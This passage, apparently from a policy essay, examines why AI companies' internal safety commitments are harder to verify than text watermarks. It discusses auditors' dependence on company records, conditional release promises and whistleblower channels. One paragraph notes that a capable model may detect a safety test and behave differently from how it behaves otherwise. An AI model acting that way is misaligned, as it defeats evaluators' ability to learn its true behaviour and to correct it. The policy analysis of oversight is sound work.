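Legislative proposals have begun to include similar ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses principles proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which include testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. A legal duty would address silent withdrawal, because a company could no longer leave when the findings became uncomfortable.

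### Where the comparison with watermarks fails

A text watermark leaves evidence in the product, but most safety work leaves none. A customer cannot tell from a model's answer how many chips the safety team had, whether managers overruled a warning, or what a more capable model was doing inside the company.

Outsiders can generate as much chatbot text as they need to test for a watermark. But to check a company's past training runs or safety meetings, an auditor has to start from records that the company kept. If those records omit a training run, sampling more of them will not reveal it.

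Many safety promises are also conditional. A watermark should be present every day, so testing ten passages can reveal a failure. A company that promises to delay a release if a model proves too dangerous may go years without having to keep that promise. Its record during those years would be weak evidence of what it would do under pressure. The company also usually decides whether the condition has been met, as Anthropic did with the early warning threshold that METR thought it might have crossed.

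Safety testing has to allow for the model's behaviour as well as the company's, because a capable model may detect a test and behave differently even if nobody at the company intended it to. Watermarking software applies the same rule whether or not a researcher is watching, unless someone has programmed it otherwise.

Safeguards in public products are a better comparison for watermarking. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions, record whether it refuses, and repeat the test after an update. However, some claims about watermarks, such as the claim that they do not identify users, are as hard to check as any internal practice.

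Employees may be the best source of evidence about conduct inside a company. The public learned about OpenAI's compute shortfall from people who had worked there or knew the team, not from an audit. In the Paris Call, governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks, but this promise has no deadline, and neither do the developers' promises. Brundage and colleagues include rewards for employees who reveal unreported computing power, though only at level 4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.
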